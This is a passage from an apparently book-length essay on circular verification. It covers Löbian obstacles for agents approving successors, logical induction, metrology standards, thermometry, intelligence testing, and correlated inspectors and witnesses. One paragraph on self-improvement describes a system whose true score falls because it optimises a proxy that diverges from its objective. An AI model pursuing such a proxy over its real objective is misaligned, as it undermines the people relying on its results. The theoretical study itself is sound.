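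### Whether people do better

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines. He thought that a machine that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that PA is consistent, whereas a person can see that it is.

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then PA doesn't prove its own consistency, and PA proves this conditional too. To conclude that PA is consistent, a person has to rely on her belief that its axioms are true. A programmer can build the same assumption into a machine by adding PA's consistency as an axiom. The machine then can't prove the consistency of its new system, but the person can't prove the consistency of all her own principles either. If her mathematical reasoning follows some consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem applies to her too. It may not apply if she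 sometimes contradicts herself, but inconsistency is hardly an advantage, and machines can also be inconsistent.

### The Löbian obstacle

For a machine that acts on proofs, the limit becomes a practical problem when it has to decide whether to build another machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose a robot acts only when it has proved in PA that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that thinks faster and follows the same rule. It can't work out every future action of the successor in advance, and if it could, it would hardly need one. So it has to argue in general terms:

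1. The successor will do only what it has proved in PA to be safe.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The robot cannot prove line 2. It needs "if PA proves this action is safe, the action is safe" for actions nobody has examined yet, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The robot therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

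We might give the robot an extra axiom that PA is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses PA with the extra axiom, so its successor will be weaker than it is. We can repeat this step, each time adding an axiom that the previous system is sound. After a hundred steps, the robot can approve a line of at most a hundred successors, each one step weaker than the last. Even if we continue the steps through the infinite ordinals, the line of successors must end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, which is the fact that Gentzen used.

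Nor can the rule be repaired by relaxing it so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if the robot can prove that it is acceptable. "If this action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable" then holds by definition, so by Löb's theorem the robot can prove that every action is acceptable, including unsafe ones.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents whose deductive power never falls below a fixed level. In one, the agents' systems prove that ZF, a standard set theory, is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. In the other, each proof holds for an unknown number of generations, and that number drops by one with each successor. The number can be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear how the agent would interpret it.

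Too much trust in one's own future proofs is also dangerous. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a procrastination paradox, in which an agent must make sure that somebody presses a button, but the day doesn't matter. Today the agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, and that whatever its later self proves is true. It concludes that it can safely wait until tomorrow. Tomorrow it reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. As with the farmer's sheep, each step depends on a further one, without end.

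Nik Weaver proposed in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the second agent be allowed to think but not act. The first agent then only has to endorse particular judgments, not give general permission. This seems sensible because the first agent can check a finished proof line by line, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. But the first agent must approve everything, which limits how much it gains if the second agent is faster.

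The problem also affects logics unrelated to building robots. Philosophers and game theorists often assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows that its knowledge is always true. If □ means "the agent knows", they have assumed line 1 of Löb's proof for every P. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. Standard logics of belief do too, and for them it is enough to assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this. The older logics remain usable in most of their ordinary applications, which don't need such sentences.

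### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real machine finds only proofs that fit in its memory. For any particular limit, say a million symbols, PA does prove "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P". If such a proof exists, PA proves P. If none exists, PA can confirm this by checking every string up to that length, but the confirmation would be far longer than a million symbols, and so too long for a machine with that limit.

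Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of Löb's theorem holds even when proof length is limited. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, and let the permitted proof length grow fast enough with k. Roughly, if the system proves for all k at once that P(k) is true whenever P(k) has a proof within the limit, then it proves P(k) for every large enough k. Limited memory therefore doesn't remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

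Critch also applied the theorem to two programs that can each cooperate or cheat. Each reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If a short enough proof existed that both will cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By the bounded theorem, there is such a proof when the limit on proof length is high enough, so the programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Nothing is wrong with this circle because the proof helps bring about what it proves, whereas Roxanne's record of matches had no effect on how much fuel was in her tank.

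### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that, instead of proving sentences, gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities as a slow theorem prover supplies results. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited sum.

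For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this is unimpressive by itself, since a program that presumed every system consistent until someone found a contradiction would do the same. But given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent systems, a logical inductor also learns to give their consistency a low probability, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. Its probabilities therefore depend on whether the systems are actually consistent. Its probability that PA has no contradiction of any length does not converge to 0 or 1.

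The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later probabilities. In rough form:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least about 90% now, conditional on giving it more than 90% later. It treats its later probabilities as better informed because they result from more computation. Its current probability for a sentence is also about equal to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. This related theorem resembles the conservation of expected evidence.

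Consider the sentence "On Friday the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%." If Friday's probability is above 80%, the sentence is false, so an inductor that could see that probability exactly should not defer to it. For sentences of this kind, the actual prices get so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, explains that the self-trust theorem gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, which is enough to avoid the paradox.

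This kind of self-trust is not evidence that the inductor is reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the theorem with ordinary mathematics, and a reader who accepts their proof is relying on them rather than on the inductor. They also call the algorithm impractical. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they would be of little help to someone who had to decide soon whether to switch on a particular successor.

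### Trust without proof

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard questioned whether proof was the right requirement. To prove something about its environment, an agent must first assume how probable different environments are and how reliable its memory is. Hibbard considers these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. His argument weakens the case for demanding proof, but an agent that relies on statistics must still decide whether to trust its successor's calculations.

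In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. As with Lewis's immodesty, an agent with poor judgment may pass this test.

Some agents fail even this test. Suppose someone can predict an agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, though, it would want its later self to pay, since that is worth $45 on average, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

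Under updateless decision theory, an agent avoids this conflict by doing what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues prove that if rewards depend only on what an agent does and not on how it decides, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes only one choice has no later decisions to trust.

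They then turn to an agent that makes each choice separately, which can lead it to settle for a worse outcome. Suppose it must twice choose between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. To prove that this agent wouldn't modify itself, they have to assume that it never settles for a worse outcome in this way. They admit that its trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". This comes close to premise circularity, and they then look for weaker assumptions. One of these, which they name "Faith in Joint Argmax", is roughly that the agent expects whatever its later calculation selects to be at least as good as any action it could name now.

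Most work from 2026 settles for less than full certification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle prevents a system from fully certifying a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that a self-improving system needs a faithful model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications. One advantage of such a model is that people could check its predictions against what the system then does, and might find them wrong.

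*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) compares the limits it describes on self-improvement with the Löbian obstacle and with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The paper also describes a failure in which a system's true score falls, even though its goals never change, because the proxy it uses differs from its objective. Proving that the system reasons soundly would not prevent this, because a sound proof that a change will raise the proxy doesn't show that the proxy measures the right thing.

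## Measures that define the quantity they measure

A proxy can fail to measure a quantity only if the quantity is something other than the proxy's own result. When people define a quantity as whatever a certain object or procedure gives, it is hard to see what failure would be. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) was the standard metre, a metal bar in Paris. A metre was then defined as the distance between two marks on this bar. Wittgenstein wrote that the bar was the one thing of which we could say neither that it was one metre long nor that it was not. We can measure a table with a metre rule copied from other rules that go back to the bar, but there was no separate standard against which to measure the bar itself.

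Wittgenstein wrote that one can say neither that the standard metre in Paris is one metre long nor that it is not. *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre* (Müller, 2023) reports a consensus that he meant this, though a few readers think he was only trying the idea out. Saul Kripke treated it as Wittgenstein's actual view and disagreed. Nathan Salmon, in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, quotes Kripke's reply: "This seems a very 'extraordinary property', actually, for any stick to have." Kripke thought the stick was obviously a metre long but could have been a different length.

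Kripke imagines people introducing the metre by pointing to a stick, S, at a particular time, t₀. From then on, "one metre" names the length S actually had at t₀, even when they discuss what might have happened. But if somebody had heated the stick beforehand, "the length of S at t₀" would have referred to a greater length. As lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame explain, Kripke calls the first expression rigid and the second non-rigid, and concludes that "S is one metre long at t₀" is true but could have been false. The people who introduced the unit can still know that it is true without measuring anything.

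Whether the stick could have had another length is a separate question from whether a measurement could have shown that it wasn't a metre long. Kripke seems right about the first, but definitional circularity concerns the second, and Wittgenstein had a point there. *Systems of Measurement* (2005) reaches a similar compromise. It accepts Kripke's conclusion as strictly correct, but argues that the metric system is still relative in something like the way Wittgenstein seems to have thought.

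Whether the length of the standard bar S can change in metres depends on whether the definition includes a date. If a metre is the length that S had at t₀, S can later shrink to less than a metre. If a metre is the length of S at any given moment, S is always one metre long, and when it shrinks, the height in metres of every unchanged door increases.

### The kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a safe near Paris. The definition did not specify a date at which the cylinder's mass counted. If a technician had shaved 1% off the cylinder, its mass would still have been one kilogram, and the measured mass of an unchanged one-kilogram bag of flour would have risen by about ten grams.

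The real changes were much smaller. BIPM made official copies of the prototype, stored them alongside it, and compared them with it only a few times in a century. By about 1990, the copies had gained an average of roughly 50 micrograms relative to the prototype. EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, a picture caption credited to BIPM, says that "no one really knows why".

By definition, the copies had gained mass. But weighing could not show what had happened to the metal, because a balance gives only the difference in mass between two objects. A difference of 50 micrograms is equally probable whether the prototype lost that much or the copies gained it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The fact that there were six copies and only one prototype is not strong evidence that the prototype changed, because the copies were made of the same alloy and had spent the century in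 the same safe, so whatever happened to one could easily have happened to all six.

Metrologists had agreed that the definition of the kilogram applied to the prototype just after washing by a prescribed method, because otherwise a film of grime on the cylinder would have made everything else lighter by definition. When BIPM washed the prototype in 2014, it lost 16.8 micrograms, and the copies lost about the same. The differences between them had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous comparison, so the earlier drift had stopped, and nobody could explain why it had started or stopped.

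Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A laboratory can apply this definition with a Kibble balance, which sets an object's weight against an electromagnetic force that physicists can express in terms of the constant. The mass of the old metal cylinder, which used to define the kilogram, now has to be measured. Because laboratories' results still differ slightly, they use a consensus value. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, this has been 1 kg − 12 µg since 1 March 2026, which in effect makes the old prototype 12 micrograms too light.

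The prototype kilogram may not be lighter than one kilogram. BIPM gives a typical uncertainty of 21 micrograms for calibrations against the consensus value, compared with 5 for calibrations against the prototype. The old definition was therefore easier to apply precisely, but the new one makes it possible to ask whether the prototype's mass has changed.

The new definition of the kilogram also fixes one quantity, the Planck constant, so nobody can now measure that constant in these units and get a different value. But laboratories can use the definition to determine mass in more than one way. They can use a Kibble balance or calculate the number of atoms in a sphere of very pure silicon. If the two methods kept giving different masses for the same object, physicists would know that an instrument or the theory linking the methods was wrong.

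### Which thermometer is right?

People can choose their units freely, so a circular definition of the kilogram is at worst inconvenient. Circularity is a bigger problem for temperature. Anyone can make a thermometer by marking a glass tube 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then dividing the space between into a hundred equal parts. These parts represent equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, and thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer made the same way reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

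Connecting a quantity in a theory to a procedure for measuring it is known as the coordination problem. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang examined this case in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and called the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "involving a law"). Lecture slides on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give it in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
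2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. For this we need a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. We cannot test that law, because to do so we would need to know the values of X as well as Y.

In other words, to check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, one already needs a thermometer.

The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in 1772 by calculating temperatures instead of reading them. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° must give water at 50°, and that other proportions would give any temperature in between. In a mixture that should have been at 40°, a mercury thermometer read 38.6°, the closest of the seven liquids he reported. Alcohol read 33.7° and water 19.2°. De Luc wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral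 for making thermometers." But his calculation assumed that warming water from 5° to 10° takes the same amount of heat as warming it from 80° to 85°. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Deciding among the three would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs per degree, and that measurement itself requires a thermometer.

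### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set himself a more modest task. He did not try to show that any thermometer was right. He looked for types of thermometer that could not be right, using a test he called comparability:

1. Choose a type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass.
2. Build several that differ in some respect that ought not to matter, such as the kind of glass.
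3. Mark each one at the freezing and boiling points of water, so that they all agree there.
4. Expose them to the same heat at other temperatures and compare the readings.
5. If they disagree by more than experimental error, stop trusting the type.

Mercury failed. The table gives some of his readings in degrees Celsius, alongside those from an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of enclosed air.

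| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row, the two mercury thermometers are 6.5 degrees apart, and they can't both be right. Regnault didn't need to know the true temperature to see this. He needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. (One of the two might still have been right. What he had refuted was the idea that a thermometer is accurate because it has mercury in it.)

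Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. Two of them, one with about three-quarters of the other's starting pressure, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°. They could have disagreed, as mercury thermometers had, so their agreement was informative. It showed that the reading hardly depends on the air's density, but not that air expands evenly, because air that expanded unevenly in the same way at every density would also have passed the test. Water thermometers made from identical glass would agree very well with one another too, but each would give about the same reading at 1° as at 7°, because water shrinks as it warms from 0° to 4°.

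Chang also points out that several types might have passed the test but still disagreed with each other, or none might have passed. Regnault found that gases differ. When an air thermometer read 320.68, one filled with sulphuric-acid gas read 317.73. At least one of them was wrong, and the comparison alone could not show which.

Regnault's apparatus for testing air thermometers included a mercury thermometer, the instrument he had just discredited, to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This had little effect on his results because the tubes held very little air and stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers hardly differ in that range. If 1% of the air was in the tubes and the mercury was wrong by a whole degree, the final reading would have been off by a few hundredths of a degree, far too little to hide a disagreement as large as the one he had found between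 mercury thermometers.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this approach epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, in an episode with him, describes it as starting an inquiry from an imperfect position and then using the results to correct that position. Temperature measurement began with the sense of touch. People adopted thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, and they would have thrown away a device whose liquid fell in hot weather. Yet if someone holds one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then puts both into a lukewarm basin, the two hands feel different temperatures. People now use a thermometer to show that touch is wrong in such cases, although they first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with touch.

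The fixed points used to mark thermometers had to be revised. In 1776, when the Royal Society in London set up a committee on thermometers, the best instruments gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that this water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. This would have been impossible if "100°" had just meant "the temperature of water when it boils". De Luc could detect the difference because he had already marked his thermometer using ordinary water, and its readings had become more reliable than the definition used to mark it. Thermometer makers later changed the standard from boiling water to the steam above it, which has a steadier temperature.

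Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury assuming, without proof, that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple at very low temperatures, and all of them gave a freezing point of around −40°C. The instruments had different weaknesses, and there was no obvious reason for those weaknesses to produce the same number.

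Later work also answered the question that Regnault left open. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance, and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper from later in the century, experiments by Joule and Thomson established that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with this scale. Regnault's choice of air was therefore a good one, though his own evidence had not shown that.

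Chang takes the history as a reason to treat coherentism as a philosophy of progress more than of justification. Having a coherent set of beliefs about heat was not enough to settle which thermometer was right, since De Luc had one and so, some decades later, did Haüy and Dalton. Thermometry improved because people kept building instruments that could have disagreed with the ones they had. Regnault, for example, rejected mercury, which De Luc had favoured. Roxanne, by contrast, could fill a notebook without any chance of finding her fuel gauge at fault. Iteration can still fail, because if a standard and its successors all share a fault, each round of correction will preserve it.

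### Intelligence is what the tests test

The American physicist Percy Bridgman would have rejected the question of which thermometer was right. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His experiments had produced pressures that broke every existing gauge, and he had wondered what a figure for pressure could mean when nothing could measure it. He concluded that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are, strictly speaking, two concepts. He thought we may use one word for both only for convenience, and only if the results agree wherever both methods apply. Others turned these remarks into a doctrine called operationalism.

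Strict operationalism undermines Regnault's work because it implies that his two mercury thermometers measured different quantities, crystal-glass temperature and ordinary-glass temperature, each with perfect accuracy. Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Donald Gillies with the general point that if a method gives a concept its whole meaning, the method is automatically valid. Carl Hempel objected that science would have endless kinds of temperature and lose the simple laws that connect them. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

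Operationalism had its greatest influence in psychology, but the best-known definition of this kind is older than Bridgman's book. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting point for further research to extend, though people usually quote it as foolishness. He also wished that psychologists had picked a technical term instead of a word with such a broad ordinary meaning. Boring reports two findings that do not follow from the definition: people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, and scores stop rising, on average, at about age fourteen.

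In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) complained that an intelligence test is quite unlike a foot rule. People know how to isolate length, he wrote, whether in an army of soldiers or a heap of bricks, so they can check a rule against the official standard. One possible reply is that people once had no agreed way to isolate temperature either, though thermometers now measure it.

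More recently, the psychologists Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom have seriously defended Boring's definition. They start from the finding that scores on all sorts of mental tests correlate positively. The usual explanation is that a general intelligence affects every score. But the same pattern could arise without a common cause if separate abilities, such as memory and language, strengthened each other during childhood. An intelligence score would then be an index, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarizes some share prices without causing them and can't be a wrong measure of the Dow. If this second account is right, the tests measure only the total they compute, and researchers won't find a gene or brain area behind it.

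Their defence is better than a bare stipulation because it depends on a theory that could be false. If someone found a common cause, researchers could ask how well the tests track it.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists an alternative to defining a trait by its test. They addressed traits, such as anxiety, for which no available measure is good enough to serve as the standard. They called such a trait a construct and held that it gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws connecting it with other constructs and with observable things. A test of the trait is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

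In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends, and it does, at 0.45. If it measures ambition, it should correlate with career plans and social class, but it doesn't. These results could have gone the other way, so they favour anxiety over ambition.

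A test can correlate too closely with something it is expected to correlate with. Children's intelligence rises with age, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of a test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because it would measure little besides age.

They compare the history of intelligence tests to that of the thermometer. Alfred Binet's scale won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and psychologists dropped reaction time as a measure of ability because it did not agree. Later, when a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for whatever had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl say that psychology had lifted itself by its bootstraps "in a legitimate and fruitful way". This is not bootstrapping in Roxanne's sense, because the teachers' opinions did not come from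 the test. (If they had seen the scores before giving their opinions, the agreement would have been worth little.)

Once psychologists side with the test whenever it conflicts with a teacher's judgment, teachers can no longer provide evidence against it. If psychologists treat every other source the same way, they are back to defining intelligence by the test. People were justified in trusting thermometers over touch because thermometers also revealed regularities in other phenomena, such as melting points and the pressure of gases. Psychologists need the same kind of support before they trust an intelligence test over other evidence.

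Cronbach and Meehl accept that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. An investigator who likes his test can therefore always blame the theory. They allow this if he then collects new data to test the altered theory, but nobody should rely on the test for final decisions about people until the results are in. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out this kind of testing, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

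The three views differ over what could show that an intelligence test is wrong:

| View | What "intelligence" means | What could count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict operationalism | The score on this test | Nothing, unless somebody gave or marked it incorrectly |
| Index | A weighted total of chosen abilities | Nothing could show it to be inaccurate, but poor predictions of success at school or work would make it a bad index |
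| Construct | A trait that helps explain the scores and other behaviour | Failed predictions, where the theory behind them has good independent support |

### When a definition does harm

Definitions can't be false, and most stipulated ones are harmless. They mislead people who reach a conclusion using the defined sense of a word and then read it in the ordinary sense. For example, when the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal prototype, it was true by definition that the prototype's copies had gained about 50 micrograms. A chemist who looked for the substance that had settled on the copies would have assumed that they had physically changed, when the prototype might have changed instead.

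Boring describes a more serious case. During the First World War, psychologists tested American recruits on a large scale and reported that their average "mental age" was about fourteen. The public was alarmed. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A person's intelligence is their capacity to do well in the tests.
2. A person has a mental age of fourteen if they do as well as the average fourteen-year-old.
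3. The average recruit does as well as the average fourteen-year-old.
4. So the average American man has the intelligence of a fourteen-year-old.
5. So the average American man has the mind of a child.

Lines 1 and 2 are definitions, and line 3 is a finding. Line 4 follows if the recruits were typical. Line 5 does not follow, because it uses "intelligence" in its ordinary sense, which includes judgement and knowledge of the world.

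Replacing the defined word with its definition can expose the slip. Line 4 then becomes "the average American man does as well in these tests as the average fourteen-year-old", which is what we should expect if scores stop rising at fourteen. Suppose the average score is 40 at the age of twelve, 50 at fourteen and 50 ever after. The average adult then has a mental age of fourteen. If everyone in the country had scored twice as high, the averages would be 80, 100 and 100, and the average adult would still have a mental age of fourteen. When the children and the adults come from the same population, the figure measures the age at which scores level off, not how clever anybody is. Boring remarks that with respect to height, Americans are a nation of twenty-year-olds. He adds that there might have been cause for alarm if other nations had averaged sixteen, but nobody had any reason to think so.

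Line 5 could still be true, but it needs evidence that adults who score like fourteen-year-olds also judge and work like them. Boring's limited evidence pointed the other way. Some of the army's surgeons had low scores, but he reports that there was no question about their knowledge or skill.

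## What makes a check independent

The army surgeons' low scores counted against the intelligence test because people knew how able the surgeons were from their work, not from their scores. A check has to be separate from the thing it checks in the sense that the two don't tend to go wrong on the same occasions. Their results can still be related. A good test of ability should usually agree with a surgeon's work, since both depend on how able he is.

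So we have to define a check as independent if, with the truth held fixed, errors in the thing it checks do not make its own errors more likely. Roxanne's dipstick meets this condition. When the tank is half full, the gauge and the dipstick should both show it, but a stuck gauge needle does not affect the dipstick.

### Two inspectors

Suppose Nora and Paul inspect castings in a factory. Each of them passes every good casting and also passes 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, Paul passes 10% of the bad castings that Nora has passed, so 1% get past both. More generally, if each passes a share $p$ of the bad castings and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

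$$P(\text{both pass} \mid \text{bad}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the two inspectors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of the bad castings. That is more than six times the 1% that would get through if their misses were independent, although each inspector still misses 10%.

A shared blind spot can produce this correlation. Suppose 100 of 1,600 bad castings have an internal crack that nobody can see from outside. Nora and Paul each pass all 100, and each also passes a random 4% of the other 1,500, which is 60, for a total of 160, or 10%. Paul catches nearly all of Nora's 60 random mistakes but none of the 100 cracked castings. Hiring more inspectors would help very little if they also work by looking, because they would miss the same cracks.

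| Inspectors | Bad castings that pass them all, if errors are independent | Bad castings that pass them all, if nobody can see cracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.26% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 6.25% |

If one inspector passes the casting, the likelihood ratio in favour of it being good is 10. If two inspectors pass it, the ratio is 100 if their errors are independent, but only 15.6 if they share the blind spot. Adding more inspectors with the same blind spot cannot raise the ratio above 16.

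The factory would do better to hire Ivy, who taps each casting and listens. She passes 30% of bad castings, but she misses cracked ones no more often than other bad ones. Together, Nora and Ivy pass 10% × 30%, or 3%, of bad castings, which is less than half of what Nora and Paul let through.

A manager cannot learn how often two inspectors make the same mistake just by counting how often they agree. If half of all castings are bad, two inspectors with Nora's accuracy and independent errors will agree on 91% of castings. Nora and Paul agree on 96.4%, and the extra agreement consists partly of mistakes they make together, which the manager can find only by sawing some castings open.

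### Witnesses who tell the same story

Independence isn't enough to make a check useful, since a coin toss is independent of everybody's errors too.

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He thought their agreement could make the story highly probable even if each report alone supported it only slightly. Suppose one of 100 villagers has stolen a horse. Each witness has a 10% chance of having recognized the thief, and otherwise names a villager at random. If one witness names Tom, the probability that Tom is the thief rises from 1% to about 11%. If a second independent witness names him, it rises to about 60%, and a third raises it to about 95%.

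Lewis held that this works only if each witness has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, however little credibility each had alone. This mattered for coherentism because it would allow beliefs to justify one another even if none had support of its own.

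Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that BonJour was wrong on the usual understanding of independence. Let $A$ be the claim that Tom did it, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that he did. If the reports are independent given the truth, their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg A)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}$$

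A report that is worthless alone has a ratio of 1, and 1 × 1 is still 1. Three villagers who are only guessing are just as likely to agree on Tom if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so their agreement is no evidence against him, even though three guessers will name the same person only once in 10,000 times. BonJour's view is tempting, I think because we would suspect that three strangers who all named Tom had seen something. Anyone who suspects this already gave them some chance of having seen something, and so some credibility.

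Huemer no longer considers his proof a refutation of coherentism, because he now prefers other definitions. Under his newer one, a report is worthless on its own if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. Agreement can then raise the probability. But such a report also raises the probability slightly before anyone has heard from the other witness, since he may agree, so Lewis's point seems to hold. The encyclopedia's own objection is that the new definitions separate coherentism from the way people normally apply probability.

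Witnesses must also do more than repeat one another. The miller only repeated the grain buyer's own finding back to him. Reports that each support a claim can count against it when taken together. If two witnesses describe the thief in the same forty words, a listener may reasonably conclude that somebody coached them.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, however fit is measured, a set of reports that fits together better is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. They compared two sets of three claims, and invented figures can show how the proof works. Suppose three witnesses each report a different fact about a burglary, and three others each report a different fact about a fire.

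| | Burglary | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: all three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Beforehand: exactly one false | 10% | 30% |
| Beforehand: exactly two false | 80% | 0% |
| Beforehand: all three false | 0% | 60% |
| All true, given reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each | 29% | 31% |
| All true, given reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 each | 85% | 77% |

The story about the fire is more likely to be true than the story about the burglary if the witnesses are poor, but less likely if they are good. A measure of fit depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two stories the same way whoever tells them, and it will be wrong in one of the two cases. However, the encyclopedia reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. Even so, judging how strongly agreement supports a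 story requires knowing something about the witnesses.

### Using the same data twice

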